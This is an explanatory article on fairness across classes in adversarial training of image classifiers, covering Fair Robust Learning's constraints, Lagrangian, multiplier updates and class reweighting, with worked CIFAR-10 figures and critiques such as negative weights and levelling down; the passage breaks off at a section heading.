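# Fair robust learning: reweighting and remargining classes in adversarial training

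## Adversarial training and its errors, class by class

Adversarial training makes a classifier, most often an image classifier, harder to fool. An attack program slightly alters each training image to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. The method works, but it protects some classes far better than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally sized classes. Under attack, the network still recognised about two thirds of the cars but only about a sixth of the cats. They named this disparity the robust fairness problem, and researchers have since proposed several methods to even out the errors across classes.

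In this literature, a classifier is fair if it has similar error rates on all output labels, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 8, rather than across protected groups such as races or sexes. Xu and colleagues worry that a face-identification system could protect some ethnic communities less well than others, but their experiments cover only animals, vehicles and house-number digits.

### Attacks, and training against them

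An adversarial example is an input changed too little for a person to notice, but enough for the classifier to get it wrong. It is hard to test whether a person would notice a change, so researchers usually set a budget, ε, that limits its size. The common budget for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value move up or down by at most 8/255 of its full range. An attack may use any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

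Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training problem in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label, θ the network's adjustable weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The average covers all images regardless of class, so good results on cars can offset poor ones on cats, and the formula includes no penalty for this imbalance.

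Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, uses the projection Π to pull back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. For example, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255. Five steps are enough to reach the edge of that budget, and the rest move along it. PGD adversarial training replaces the original images with the altered ones and otherwise trains as usual.

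PGD finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of test images and got similar final losses, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Because PGD can still miss failures, it gives only a lower bound on how often a classifier can fail. Stronger suites such as AutoAttack usually find more failures.

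Zhang and colleagues split the loss in two. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and x′ is an attacked version of it. The natural term, L(f(x), y), penalises wrong answers on clean images. The robustness term penalises any change of output between the clean image and its attacked copy, and the true label does not appear in it at all. The weight 1/λ sets the rate of exchange. With a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 took accuracy under attack from 26.5% up to 50.6%, and accuracy on clean images from 91.3% down to 81.7%. For fairness the split is useful because it offers two quantities to adjust for each class, where PGD training has one.

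### Natural, boundary and robust error

Behind the two terms of TRADES stand two error rates that one can simply count. For a class i, and with f(x) now meaning the label the classifier settles on, the definitions are:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y \;\big|\; y=i\big]$$

$$R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)=\Pr\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \;\big|\; y=i\big]$$

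$$R_{\text{rob}}(f,i)=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \;\big|\; y=i\big]$$

Natural error is the share of the class's images that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some permitted change turns wrong; the name comes from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer switches. Robust error is the share on which it fails either way. Since δ = 0 is a permitted change, every natural error is also a robust error. What remains of the robust errors is exactly the boundary errors, and no image belongs to both groups, so

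$$R_{\text{rob}}(f,i)=R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)+R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)$$

Natural error and boundary error add up to robust error only if the boundary error is limited to images the classifier gets right, f(x) = y. Zhang and colleagues include this condition, as f(X)Y > 0 in a two-class notation with labels +1 and −1. Xu and colleagues omit it from their printed class-wise version, so their formula counts any image for which some δ gives f(x+δ)·f(x) ≤ 0, even if the classifier already had it wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 30 of a class's 100 images wrong and an attack can flip 40 of the other 70. The robust error is 70%. If small changes could also flip 10 of the 30 wrong images to the right label, the sum would count those 10 twice and give 80%. This looks like only a slip of notation, since the averages they report for PGD training (15.5 natural, 40.9 boundary, 56.4 robust) add up correctly.

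Reducing natural error can greatly increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of length ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because an adversary can move any point into a strip of the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, since it has no decision boundary. The second classifier is useless, yet its robust error is lower, at 50% compared with 100%.

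### Ten classes and two different worst cases

Xu and colleagues measured natural and robust error for all ten CIFAR-10 classes on a PreAct-ResNet18, a ResNet-18 variant. For robust error, they used a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The figures are percentages from 2021, and the boundary column is robust error minus natural error.

| Class | Natural error, natural training | Natural error, PGD training | Boundary error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
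|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 33.2 | 44.9 |
| car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 68.4 |
| cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 53.9 | 74.7 |
| dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
| frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 42.3 |

Boundary error is robust error minus natural error. It is 47.9 for cat (82.7 − 34.8), 53.9 for deer (74.7 − 20.8) and 28.2 for car, with a ten-class average of 39.1. Cat has the highest natural error and deer the highest boundary error. Dog has the second-highest natural error, but its boundary error is close to the average. A method that used only robust error would prioritize cat and then deer without distinguishing cat's high natural error from deer's high boundary error, which is why the 2021 framework constrains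 the two errors separately.

Boundary error is a share of all the images in a class, and an image that the classifier already gets wrong cannot add to it. Cat's boundary error could therefore not exceed 65.2% in this network. The attack flips 73% of the cats that the network classifies correctly, compared with 68% of such deer and 30% of such cars. By that measure, cat is the most fragile class after all. This matters for any attempt to equalise boundary error, because a method that corrects misclassified cats may raise the boundary error for cat if the corrected images end up close to the boundary.

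Natural training, which uses no attacks, gives a natural error of 11.3% for cat and 1.8% for car, but a robust error of 100% for all ten classes. PGD training reduces robust error by 65.7 points for car but only 17.3 for cat, and it raises natural error by 4.3 points for car and 23.5 for cat.

How much new unfairness adversarial training introduced depends partly on whether it is measured by differences or ratios. The gap in natural error between cat and car grew from 9.5 points to 28.7, but cat's error was about six times car's before adversarial training and slightly less than six times after it. The ten-class average also nearly tripled, from 5.8% to 16.2%. Xu and colleagues ask whether the wider spread might just follow from the worse average, and their table does not rule that out for natural error. The uneven fall in robust error is harder to explain this way, because every class started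 at 100%.

The numbers are accurate to within a point or two. The paper reports cat's natural error under PGD training as 34.8% in its class tables, 33.8% as the worst class in its main results, and 32.8% in the running text. The worst class can also change with the network. On the wider WRN28, dog has a higher natural error than cat (26.2% against 24.6%), while deer still has the highest boundary error, at 58.1%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the digit 8 has the highest natural error (19.8%) and boundary error (53.9%). Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with TRADES, with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, and with randomized smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

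### Why the harder class may lose more

Xu and colleagues illustrate their proposed cause with two classes that follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The centres lie equally far from zero on opposite sides, but one class is more spread out. This wide class is harder, since even the linear classifier with the lowest natural error makes more natural errors on it. Xu and colleagues prove that the linear classifier with the lowest robust error has its boundary closer to the wide class, which raises natural error for that class and lowers it for the compact one. Their example has centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and ε = 0.5. With those values, their formulas give natural errors of 1.1% for the wide class and 0.8% for the compact one under natural training, and 1.5% and 0.5% under robust training. The gap between the classes widens in this example, while the average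 error barely changes, from 0.94% to 0.99%.

The simple example shows that the effect is possible, but not that it explains CIFAR-10. In the real network, natural error rose for every class, which the example cannot reproduce. Xu and colleagues add a version with many weak features that an attack can overturn. In that version, error rises for both classes, and rises more for the class with the wider spread. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, call the original case a toy example because it depends on particular means and variances. They analyse Gaussian classes of equal spread. If both classes are also equally common, robustness lowers accuracy on both by the same amount and no gap opens. If one class is rarer, robust training widens the gap between them. CIFAR-10 has no rare classes, so under the Gaussian account only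 unequal spread can explain its gap. The evidence for unequal spread is indirect, because Xu and colleagues judge which image classes are hard by their error rates in natural training.

### The gap in 2026

Better networks have raised robust accuracy without closing the gap between classes. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network, WideResNet28-10, with PGD at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Under a PGD attack, its robust accuracy (100 minus robust error) was 70.5% on the five easier classes (plane, car, horse, ship and truck) and 42.6% on the other five. The 2021 figures, grouped the same way, are 58.1% and 31.3%, so both groups gained 11 to 12 points and the gap went from 27 points to 28. This comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ. Under a stronger adaptive attack, Lee and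 colleagues found accuracies of 67.6% and 36.0%, a gap of nearly 32 points.

The weak classes are also much the same across models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a certified score for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The score is the average guaranteed distance an attacker must move an image before the model's answer can change. Cat scored lowest in 13 models and dog in the other four, while automobile scored highest in ten. In the model with the best leaderboard accuracy, automobile scored 0.616 and cat 0.283. The distance is Euclidean, so these scores do not translate into error rates at 8/255, and the models date from about 2018 to 2021. The models were trained by quite different methods, so Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images, particularly to how alike cats and dogs look.

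They also find that models with higher overall scores tend to have a larger gap between their best and worst class, up to 0.435. But when inequality is measured relative to the mean, their results suggest the opposite. The normalised Gini coefficient is 0.14 for the model with the widest gap, and above 0.3 for two low-scoring models with gaps of only 0.20 and 0.23. Whether more robust models are less fair therefore depends on whether one uses absolute or relative differences between classes, and the constraints of the 2021 framework use absolute ones.

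## The fairness constraints and their Lagrangian

Xu and colleagues responded to the gap between classes with Fair Robust Learning (FRL), a way of training that limits how far any class may fall behind the average. FRL has two goals. Equalized accuracy means that every class has about the same natural error, and equalized robustness means that every class has about the same robust error:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)\approx R_{\text{nat}}(f),\qquad R_{\text{rob}}(f,i)\approx R_{\text{rob}}(f)\qquad\text{for every class } i$$

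An error written without a class, such as R_nat(f), is the average over all images. The first goal comes from older fairness research, which asks for equal prediction quality across groups of people. The second goal was new in 2021. Xu and colleagues want a model that is safe overall and has no obvious weak spot.

### From goals to constraints

To make the goals usable in training, Xu and colleagues restate them as limits with some slack. Their first version is:

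$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1\\
R_{\text{rob}}(f,i)-R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le\tau_2
\end{cases}\quad\text{for every } i$$

The tolerances τ₁ and τ₂ are small positive numbers, 5 or 7 percentage points in the experiments.

This version can't penalize a class's robust error more heavily without also penalizing its natural error more heavily. In the PGD-trained network from the previous section, deer's natural error is 4.6 points above the class average, within a 5-point tolerance, but its robust error is 19.4 points above average. Most of that excess is boundary error, which is 14.8 points above average, but a penalty on robust error would also push down deer's natural error, which is already acceptable.

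Xu and colleagues therefore put the second limit on boundary error:

$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1\\
R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)-R_{\text{bndy}}(f)\le\tau_2
\end{cases}\quad\text{for every } i$$

This also changes which models count as fair. A class's robust error may now exceed the average by τ₁ + τ₂, or 10 points if both tolerances are 5, while the first version allowed only 5. But the new version is stricter in another way, because a low natural error no longer makes up for a high boundary error. For example, a class with natural error 5 points below average and boundary error 9 points above average has robust error only 4 points above average, so it passes the first version but fails the second.

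Ten classes give twenty constraints. With tolerances of 5 points, the PGD-trained network violates six of them: the constraints on natural error for bird, cat and dog, and on boundary error for bird, cat and deer.

All twenty constraints limit how much worse than average a class may be, but not how much better, so they allow larger gaps than the word "equalized" suggests. For example, if nine classes have an error of 50% and the tenth has an error of 0%, the average is 45%. The nine are 5 points above average, so the model meets a 5-point tolerance despite a 50-point gap between its best class and the rest.

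### The Lagrangian and the game

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, has no built-in means of respecting hard limits. A common solution is to turn each limit into a penalty and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Xu and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier φ, which must not be negative, and add the penalties to the objective. The result is called a Lagrangian:

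$$\begin{aligned}
L(f,\phi)={}&R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bndy}}(f)\\
&+\sum_i \phi^i_{\text{nat}}\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)-\tau_1\big)^+\\
&+\sum_i \phi^i_{\text{bndy}}\big(R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)-R_{\text{bndy}}(f)-\tau_2\big)^+
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the average robust error. The superscript + turns negative values into zero, so a class within its limit adds nothing. A class over its limit adds the excess times its multiplier. For example, if the cat class's natural error is 13.3 points over the limit and its multiplier is 0.5, the penalty is the same as for a 6.65-point rise in average robust error.

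Training then becomes a game between the model f and the multipliers φ:

$$\max_{\phi\ge 0}\;\min_f\; L(f,\phi)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize L and the multipliers to maximize it. As long as a class is over its limit, raising that class's multiplier raises L. Once every class is within its limits, all penalties are zero and L equals the average robust error. If the multipliers could grow without bound, L would stay bounded only for a model that meets every constraint.

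Strictly, the last argument needs the opposite order, with the multipliers chosen in response to the model. The two orders give the same value if L is linear in both players' choices and each player chooses from a convex, bounded set. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, so the max-min value may be lower than the min-max value. In practice, FRL alternates between the two players, and the algorithm would look the same in either order.

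### Where the method comes from

FRL adapts a method from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They studied yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, and their groups were protected attributes such as race or sex. Their Lagrangian is

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{err}(Q)+\lambda^{\top}\big(M\mu(Q)-c\big)$$

Here Q is a mixture of classifiers that makes each prediction by drawing one classifier at random and using its answer. μ(Q) lists averages for each group, such as the share of applicants who get a "yes". The matrix M turns these into differences from the overall average, c holds the tolerances, and λ holds the multipliers.

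For fixed multipliers, this expression is a sum of costs over the training examples, so minimising it is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which some mistakes count more than others. Any learning program that accepts weighted examples can solve such a problem, even if it wasn't designed for fairness. Agarwal and colleagues alternate between the two players. They compute the costs from the current multipliers, have the program find the best classifier for those costs, and then adjust the multipliers according to which constraints that classifier breaks.

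FRL keeps this alternation but uses only one inequality per constraint. Agarwal and colleagues write each equality as two inequalities, so a group can break a constraint by being too far above or too far below the average. Their final answer is also a mixture of all the classifiers found along the way, while FRL keeps training one network. Their convergence guarantee therefore does not carry over to FRL.

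Boundary error also departs from the 2018 framework, in which a constraint may depend on the classifier's prediction for each data point. Boundary error depends on the classifier's predictions for all the nearby points as well. The reduction to weighted examples covers FRL's natural-error constraints but not its boundary-error constraints. For the latter, Xu and colleagues use the robustness term from TRADES, which gradient descent can reduce.

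### The algorithm, step by step

The full procedure, which Xu and colleagues print as Algorithm 1, goes as follows:

1. Start from a network that is already robust, for example after PGD training, and set all multipliers to zero.
2. Measure each class's natural error on validation images, which play no part in training the weights.
3. Attack the validation images within the test radius and measure each class's boundary error.
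4. Adjust every multiplier according to how far its class is over or under the limit.
5. Train the network with the new multipliers, which set how heavily each class's loss terms count.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when every class is within both limits.

The adjustment in step 4 is

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi^i_{\text{nat}}&\leftarrow\phi^i_{\text{nat}}+\alpha_1\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)-\tau_1\big)\\
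\phi^i_{\text{bndy}}&\leftarrow\phi^i_{\text{bndy}}+\alpha_2\big(R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)-R_{\text{bndy}}(f)-\tau_2\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where the rates α₁ and α₂ control how quickly the multipliers move. A variant called remargining adjusts the size of a class's training perturbations in place of its boundary multiplier.

Take cat's natural error in the paper's main results, 33.8% against an average of 15.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points and a rate of 0.05, the first update is

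$$0.05\times(0.338-0.155-0.05)=0.05\times 0.133\approx 0.0067$$

Cat's natural multiplier therefore rises from 0 to about 0.0067. The highest boundary error in the same results is 55.9%, compared with an average of 40.9%, so the first update is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

These small steps add up for as long as a class stays over its limit. Xu and colleagues start the rate at 0.05 and divide it by ten every 40 epochs (passes through the training data). If the multipliers changed once per epoch and the cat class never improved, its natural multiplier would reach 0.27 after 40 epochs and 0.29 after 80. That is substantial, since each class's error has a weight of only 0.1 in a ten-class average.

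The measurements in steps 2 and 3 are noisy because Xu and colleagues set aside 300 validation images per class. For a class with a true error of 34%, the measured error is typically off by 2.7 points, and about one time in twenty it is off by more than 5 points. A class can therefore appear to cross a 5-point limit by chance. Small steps help because each multiplier sums many rounds, but every round uses the same 300 images, so some of the sampling error remains.

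### Multipliers below zero

The multipliers must not be negative, but the printed update doesn't prevent this. For example, car's natural error is 6.1%, and the average in the class table is 16.2%. This puts car 15.1 points under its limit, so its multiplier goes from 0 to −0.0075 in the first round.

If the classes are equally large, at least one natural-error multiplier must be negative after the first round, whatever the errors are. The differences between the class errors and the average error sum to zero, so the ten updates sum to −10α₁τ₁, which is −0.025 with the values above. Since the multipliers all start at zero, their sum after the first round is also −0.025.

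The update does not quite fit the printed Lagrangian either. Because of the superscript +, L does not depend on the multiplier of a class within its limit, so multipliers that followed the slope of L could rise but never fall. The update fits the more usual Lagrangian without the +, and for that one the standard practice is to reset negative multipliers to zero:

$$\phi^i_{\text{nat}}\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\phi^i_{\text{nat}}+\alpha_1\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)-\tau_1\big)\Big)$$

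With this rule, a class that comes within its limit gradually loses its extra penalty, and car's multiplier simply stays at zero.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. They keep a running score θ for each constraint, add to it or subtract from it in every round, and compute the multipliers as

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{\exp(\theta_k)}{1+\sum_{k'}\exp(\theta_{k'})}$$

The scores can be negative, but their exponentials are always positive, and the denominator keeps the sum of the multipliers below the chosen bound B. FRL's additive rule has no such upper bound.

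### What the constraints permit

FRL's constraints limit how far a class's error can be from the average error, but they don't limit the average itself. Training can bring a class with high error closer to the average by improving that class or by making the other classes worse (levelling down).

Suppose there are two classes of equal size and a tolerance of 5 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that no image lies near the decision boundary, so robust error equals natural error. All figures are percentages.

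| Outcome | Easy class | Hard class | Average | Hard class minus average | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 34 | 20 | 14 | no |
| Hard class improves a lot | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | yes |
| Hard class improves at a high price | 18 | 28 | 23 | 5 | yes |
| Only the easy class changes | 24 | 34 | 29 | 5 | yes |
| Both classes get worse | 40 | 50 | 45 | 5 | yes |

The last four outcomes all meet the constraint, so only the objective, the average error, distinguishes them. The best is the one with an average of 15%. If no available training method achieves that, the next best is the one with 23%, even though the easy class's error rises two points there for each point the hard class's error falls. If no available method improves the hard class at all, the best model that meets the constraint has errors of 24% and 34%, which raises the average error from 20% to 29%.

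With finite multipliers, the model may stay over its limit and take the penalty. At the starting point, the hard class is 9 points over its limit, so L = 20 + 9φ. The model with errors of 24 and 34 has L = 29. The two values are equal at φ = 1. The starting point has a lower L than the other model at φ = 0.5, where its L is 24.5, and a higher L at φ = 1.5, where its L is 33.5.

The same threshold applies with ten classes. Every penalty subtracts the average error, so a worse average makes every active penalty smaller. For a class within its limit, such as car, the total effect of its natural error on L is

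$$\frac{1-\sum_i\phi^i_{\text{nat}}}{10}$$

where the sum runs over the classes above their limits. If the sum exceeds 1, L falls when the network misclassifies more cars. FRL's settings probably keep it below that. If bird, cat and dog kept their initial errors and the multipliers changed once per epoch, their natural multipliers would sum to about 0.43 after 40 epochs. Car's natural error would then count a little over half as much as it did at the start. With the usual Lagrangian and no reset at zero, car's own negative multiplier would lower its weight further, and the weight would reach zero after about 20 rounds.

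Many images also lie near a real network's decision boundary, and the objective protects these much less. Suppose the network began to misclassify, without an attack, the 28.2% of cars that it now gets wrong only under attack. Car's natural error would rise from 6.1% to 34.3%, about the same as cat's. The average natural error would rise by 2.8 points, which would bring cat closer to its limit, and the average robust error would not change, because those cars already count towards it. L would fall slightly if the natural multipliers summed to more than the boundary multipliers, as they do after one round from the class table's figures (0.011 against 0.007). The constrained problem therefore does not discourage such a trade, although the smooth losses that replace these error rates during training may.

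Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the same weakness in fairness methods for groups of people. Most fairness measures constrain the difference between groups but not the level each group reaches, and the easiest way to close a gap is often to change the least certain decisions in both groups. The three authors tested this on census income data using Fairlearn, a software toolkit that includes the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, and applied three fairness measures in turn. Each time, the rate in question rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one, so the method that FRL builds on helped the worse-off group but also levelled down.

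In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained deep classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with increasingly strong penalties for unequal performance between men and women. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-off group. They argue that a large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a penalty on training errors has little to correct, and the gaps that matter appear only on new images. FRL avoids this particular problem because it measures class errors on validation images.

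Zietlow and colleagues also point out that classifiers that guess at random or always give the same answer satisfy common fairness measures perfectly. In FRL, random guessing meets the natural-error constraint because its natural error is 90% in all ten classes. Always answering "cat" violates the constraint because the error is 0% for cats and 100% for the other nine classes, which puts those nine 10 points above the average. They recommend judging methods by the accuracy of the worst-off group, which neither strategy improves much.

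One alternative is to put an absolute limit on each class's error, such as the minimum rate constraints that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. In the two-class example, a limit of 25% for each class would allow only the model with errors of 10% and 20%. The limit is hard to choose. The cat class had a robust error of 82.7% after PGD training, and perhaps no network of that size could have met a limit of 50%.

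## Reweighting: raising the loss weight of classes with high error

FRL (Reweight), the simplest variant of the framework, changes a class's weight in the training loss when the class violates a constraint. Each class has one weight for its natural error and another for its boundary error, and both follow from the Lagrangian.

### From multipliers to class weights

With Y equally frequent classes, the average natural error is the sum of the class errors divided by Y. The tolerances do not depend on the network, so they drop out, and the natural-error part of the Lagrangian becomes

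$$R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\sum_j \phi^j_{\text{nat}}\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f,j)-R_{\text{nat}}(f)\big)$$

where j runs over the classes above their limits. Class i's error enters this expression in three places: in the average error, in the class's own penalty, and in the average that every penalty subtracts. Its total coefficient is therefore

$$w_i=\frac{1}{Y}+\phi_i-\frac{1}{Y}\sum_j\phi_j=\frac{1+Y\phi_i-\sum_j\phi_j}{Y}$$

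with φ_i = 0 for a class within its limit. Boundary error has the same formula with its own multipliers.

Suppose there are ten classes and only cat is over its limit, with a multiplier of 0.2. Cat's weight rises from 0.1 to (1 + 2 − 0.2)/10 = 0.28, and every other class's weight falls from 0.1 to (1 − 0.2)/10 = 0.08, so a cat image now counts 3.5 times as much as a car image. The weights sum to 1 whatever the multipliers are, so cat's extra weight comes out of the other nine classes.

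The weights are less obvious when several violations occur at once. The next table shows them after 40 epochs, assuming that the errors never change and no multiplier goes below zero. It uses the class errors of the PGD-trained network, tolerances of 5 points and an update rate of 0.05. Real errors would change, so the figures only illustrate how the formula distributes weight.

| Class | Natural multiplier | Natural weight | Boundary multiplier | Boundary weight |
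|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.07 |
| bird | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| deer | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| each of the other six | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.07 |

The bird class exceeds both limits but gains no weight on either error. A class gains weight on an error only if its multiplier for that error is above the ten-class average. Cat and dog raise that average for natural error, and deer and cat raise it for boundary error.

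### Negative weights

Once the multipliers sum to more than 1, a class within its limit has a negative weight. With multipliers of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 each for bird and dog, car's natural weight would be (1 − 1.2)/10 = −0.02. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of class-weighted adversarial training in which the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. FRL's weights always sum to 1 but can be negative.

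Neither Algorithm 1 nor Xu and colleagues' description of their experimental settings includes a floor for the class weights, so any safeguard would have to be in the released code. If negative multipliers are reset to zero, the lack of a floor may not matter on CIFAR-10, because the multipliers then probably sum to well below 1. The risk is greater with more classes, because the sum grows with the number of violations while the threshold stays at 1. If 30 of 100 classes were each 10 points over the limit, their multipliers would sum to more than 1 after seven epochs. Xu and colleagues tested FRL only on data with ten classes.

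### Smooth losses in place of error rates

The constraints concern error rates, and gradient descent cannot reduce an error rate directly. A tiny change to the network almost never changes the label it gives to an image, so the error rate stays flat and then jumps. FRL therefore applies its weights to the two smooth terms of TRADES:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i w^i_{\text{nat}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(f(x),y)\,\big|\,y=i\big]+\sum_i w^i_{\text{bndy}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\Big|\,y=i\Big]$$

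CE is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/p′_k), which compares the probabilities for the clean image, p_k, with those for the attacked image, p′_k, and is zero if the attack doesn't change them. FRL trains the network on these two losses but still adjusts the multipliers using error counts on validation images.

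Loss and error can change by very different amounts. If the probability of "cat" for a cat image rises from 1% to 10%, cross-entropy falls from 4.6 to 2.3, but the image is still misclassified. With two labels, a rise from 49% to 51% corrects the error but lowers cross-entropy by only 0.04. Similarly, for the divergence term, an attack that moves the two probabilities from 52/48 to 48/52 flips the predicted label but gives a divergence of only 0.003. An attack that moves them from 90/10 to 55/45 gives a divergence of 0.29 without changing the predicted label.

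The divergence ignores the true label. If the network classifies an image of a deer as a horse with the same probabilities before and after the attack, the image adds nothing to the divergence or to the boundary error. A heavier boundary weight can therefore reward stable wrong predictions as well as stable correct ones, and only the cross-entropy term discourages the wrong ones.

Negative weights are also more dangerous with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, than with an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. With a negative weight on cars, the network could keep lowering the total loss by giving "car" an ever smaller probability on car images.

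### The deer experiment

Xu and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the weight of the boundary term for deer, from 1 to 4.5 times that of the other classes. As the weight rose, deer's boundary error fell and its natural error rose. They conclude that reweighting trades one error for the other within a class and cannot make the class more robust relative to the rest. Their account is not quite consistent, because they say earlier in the paper that even a large weight does not sufficiently reduce the boundary error.

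The trade is possible because a deer image can stop being a boundary error in two ways. The network can classify it correctly under attack, or it can misclassify the clean image. Only the first lowers robust error. If 10 of every 100 deer images in the PGD-trained network went from boundary errors to natural errors, deer's natural error would rise from 20.8% to 30.8% and its boundary error would fall from 53.9% to 43.9%, but its robust error would stay the same. Deer's boundary error would be within a point of its limit, but its natural error would be almost 9 points over its own. FRL would then raise deer's natural multiplier, which counteracts the boundary multiplier.

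FRL can raise a class's boundary weight relative to its natural weight by more than the experiment did. In the 40-epoch table, deer's boundary weight is 4.7 times its natural weight. The ratio is this high partly because violations by cat, dog and bird reduced deer's natural weight from 0.10 to 0.06, whereas the experiment left the natural weight unchanged.

However, natural and boundary error need not trade off one for one. When Xu and colleagues raised the TRADES weight 1/λ from 1 to 6 for all classes, average boundary error fell by 13.2 points and average natural error rose by 5.0, so the network became more robust overall. The deer result also covers only one class in one dataset, and they show it in a plot without a table of values.

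Raising both of a class's terms together differs from raising only one, because it takes weight from other classes without changing the balance within the class. Li and Liu (2023) tested this in *WAT*, using TRADES and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They varied the weight of the least robust class (class 4, which is cat if classes are numbered from 1) from 0.05 to 0.25 and split the rest equally among the other nine. Between 0.05 and 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy rose by 23.1%, while average robust accuracy fell by only 0.09%. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Between 0.15 and 0.25, both accuracies fell. The weight of 0.28 in the worked example for cat is above this range, although it applies to only one of the two terms.

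Hardy (2022) found a similar result in a replication of FRL, *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, which used a much smaller model and dataset so that all the experiments fit into about ten GPU hours. Raising the weights on both the natural and the robust errors of poorly performing classes narrowed the gaps in both. This does not contradict the deer experiment, which raised the weight on only one of the two errors.

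Reweighting can reduce unequal robustness, but apparently more by lowering natural error than by lowering boundary error. In the main CIFAR-10 results for FRL (Reweight) with 5-point tolerances, worst-class robust error fell from 82.7% to 73.3%, while worst-class boundary error fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. This suits the cat class much better than the deer class, whose natural error was within its limit from the start.

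### One weight per class

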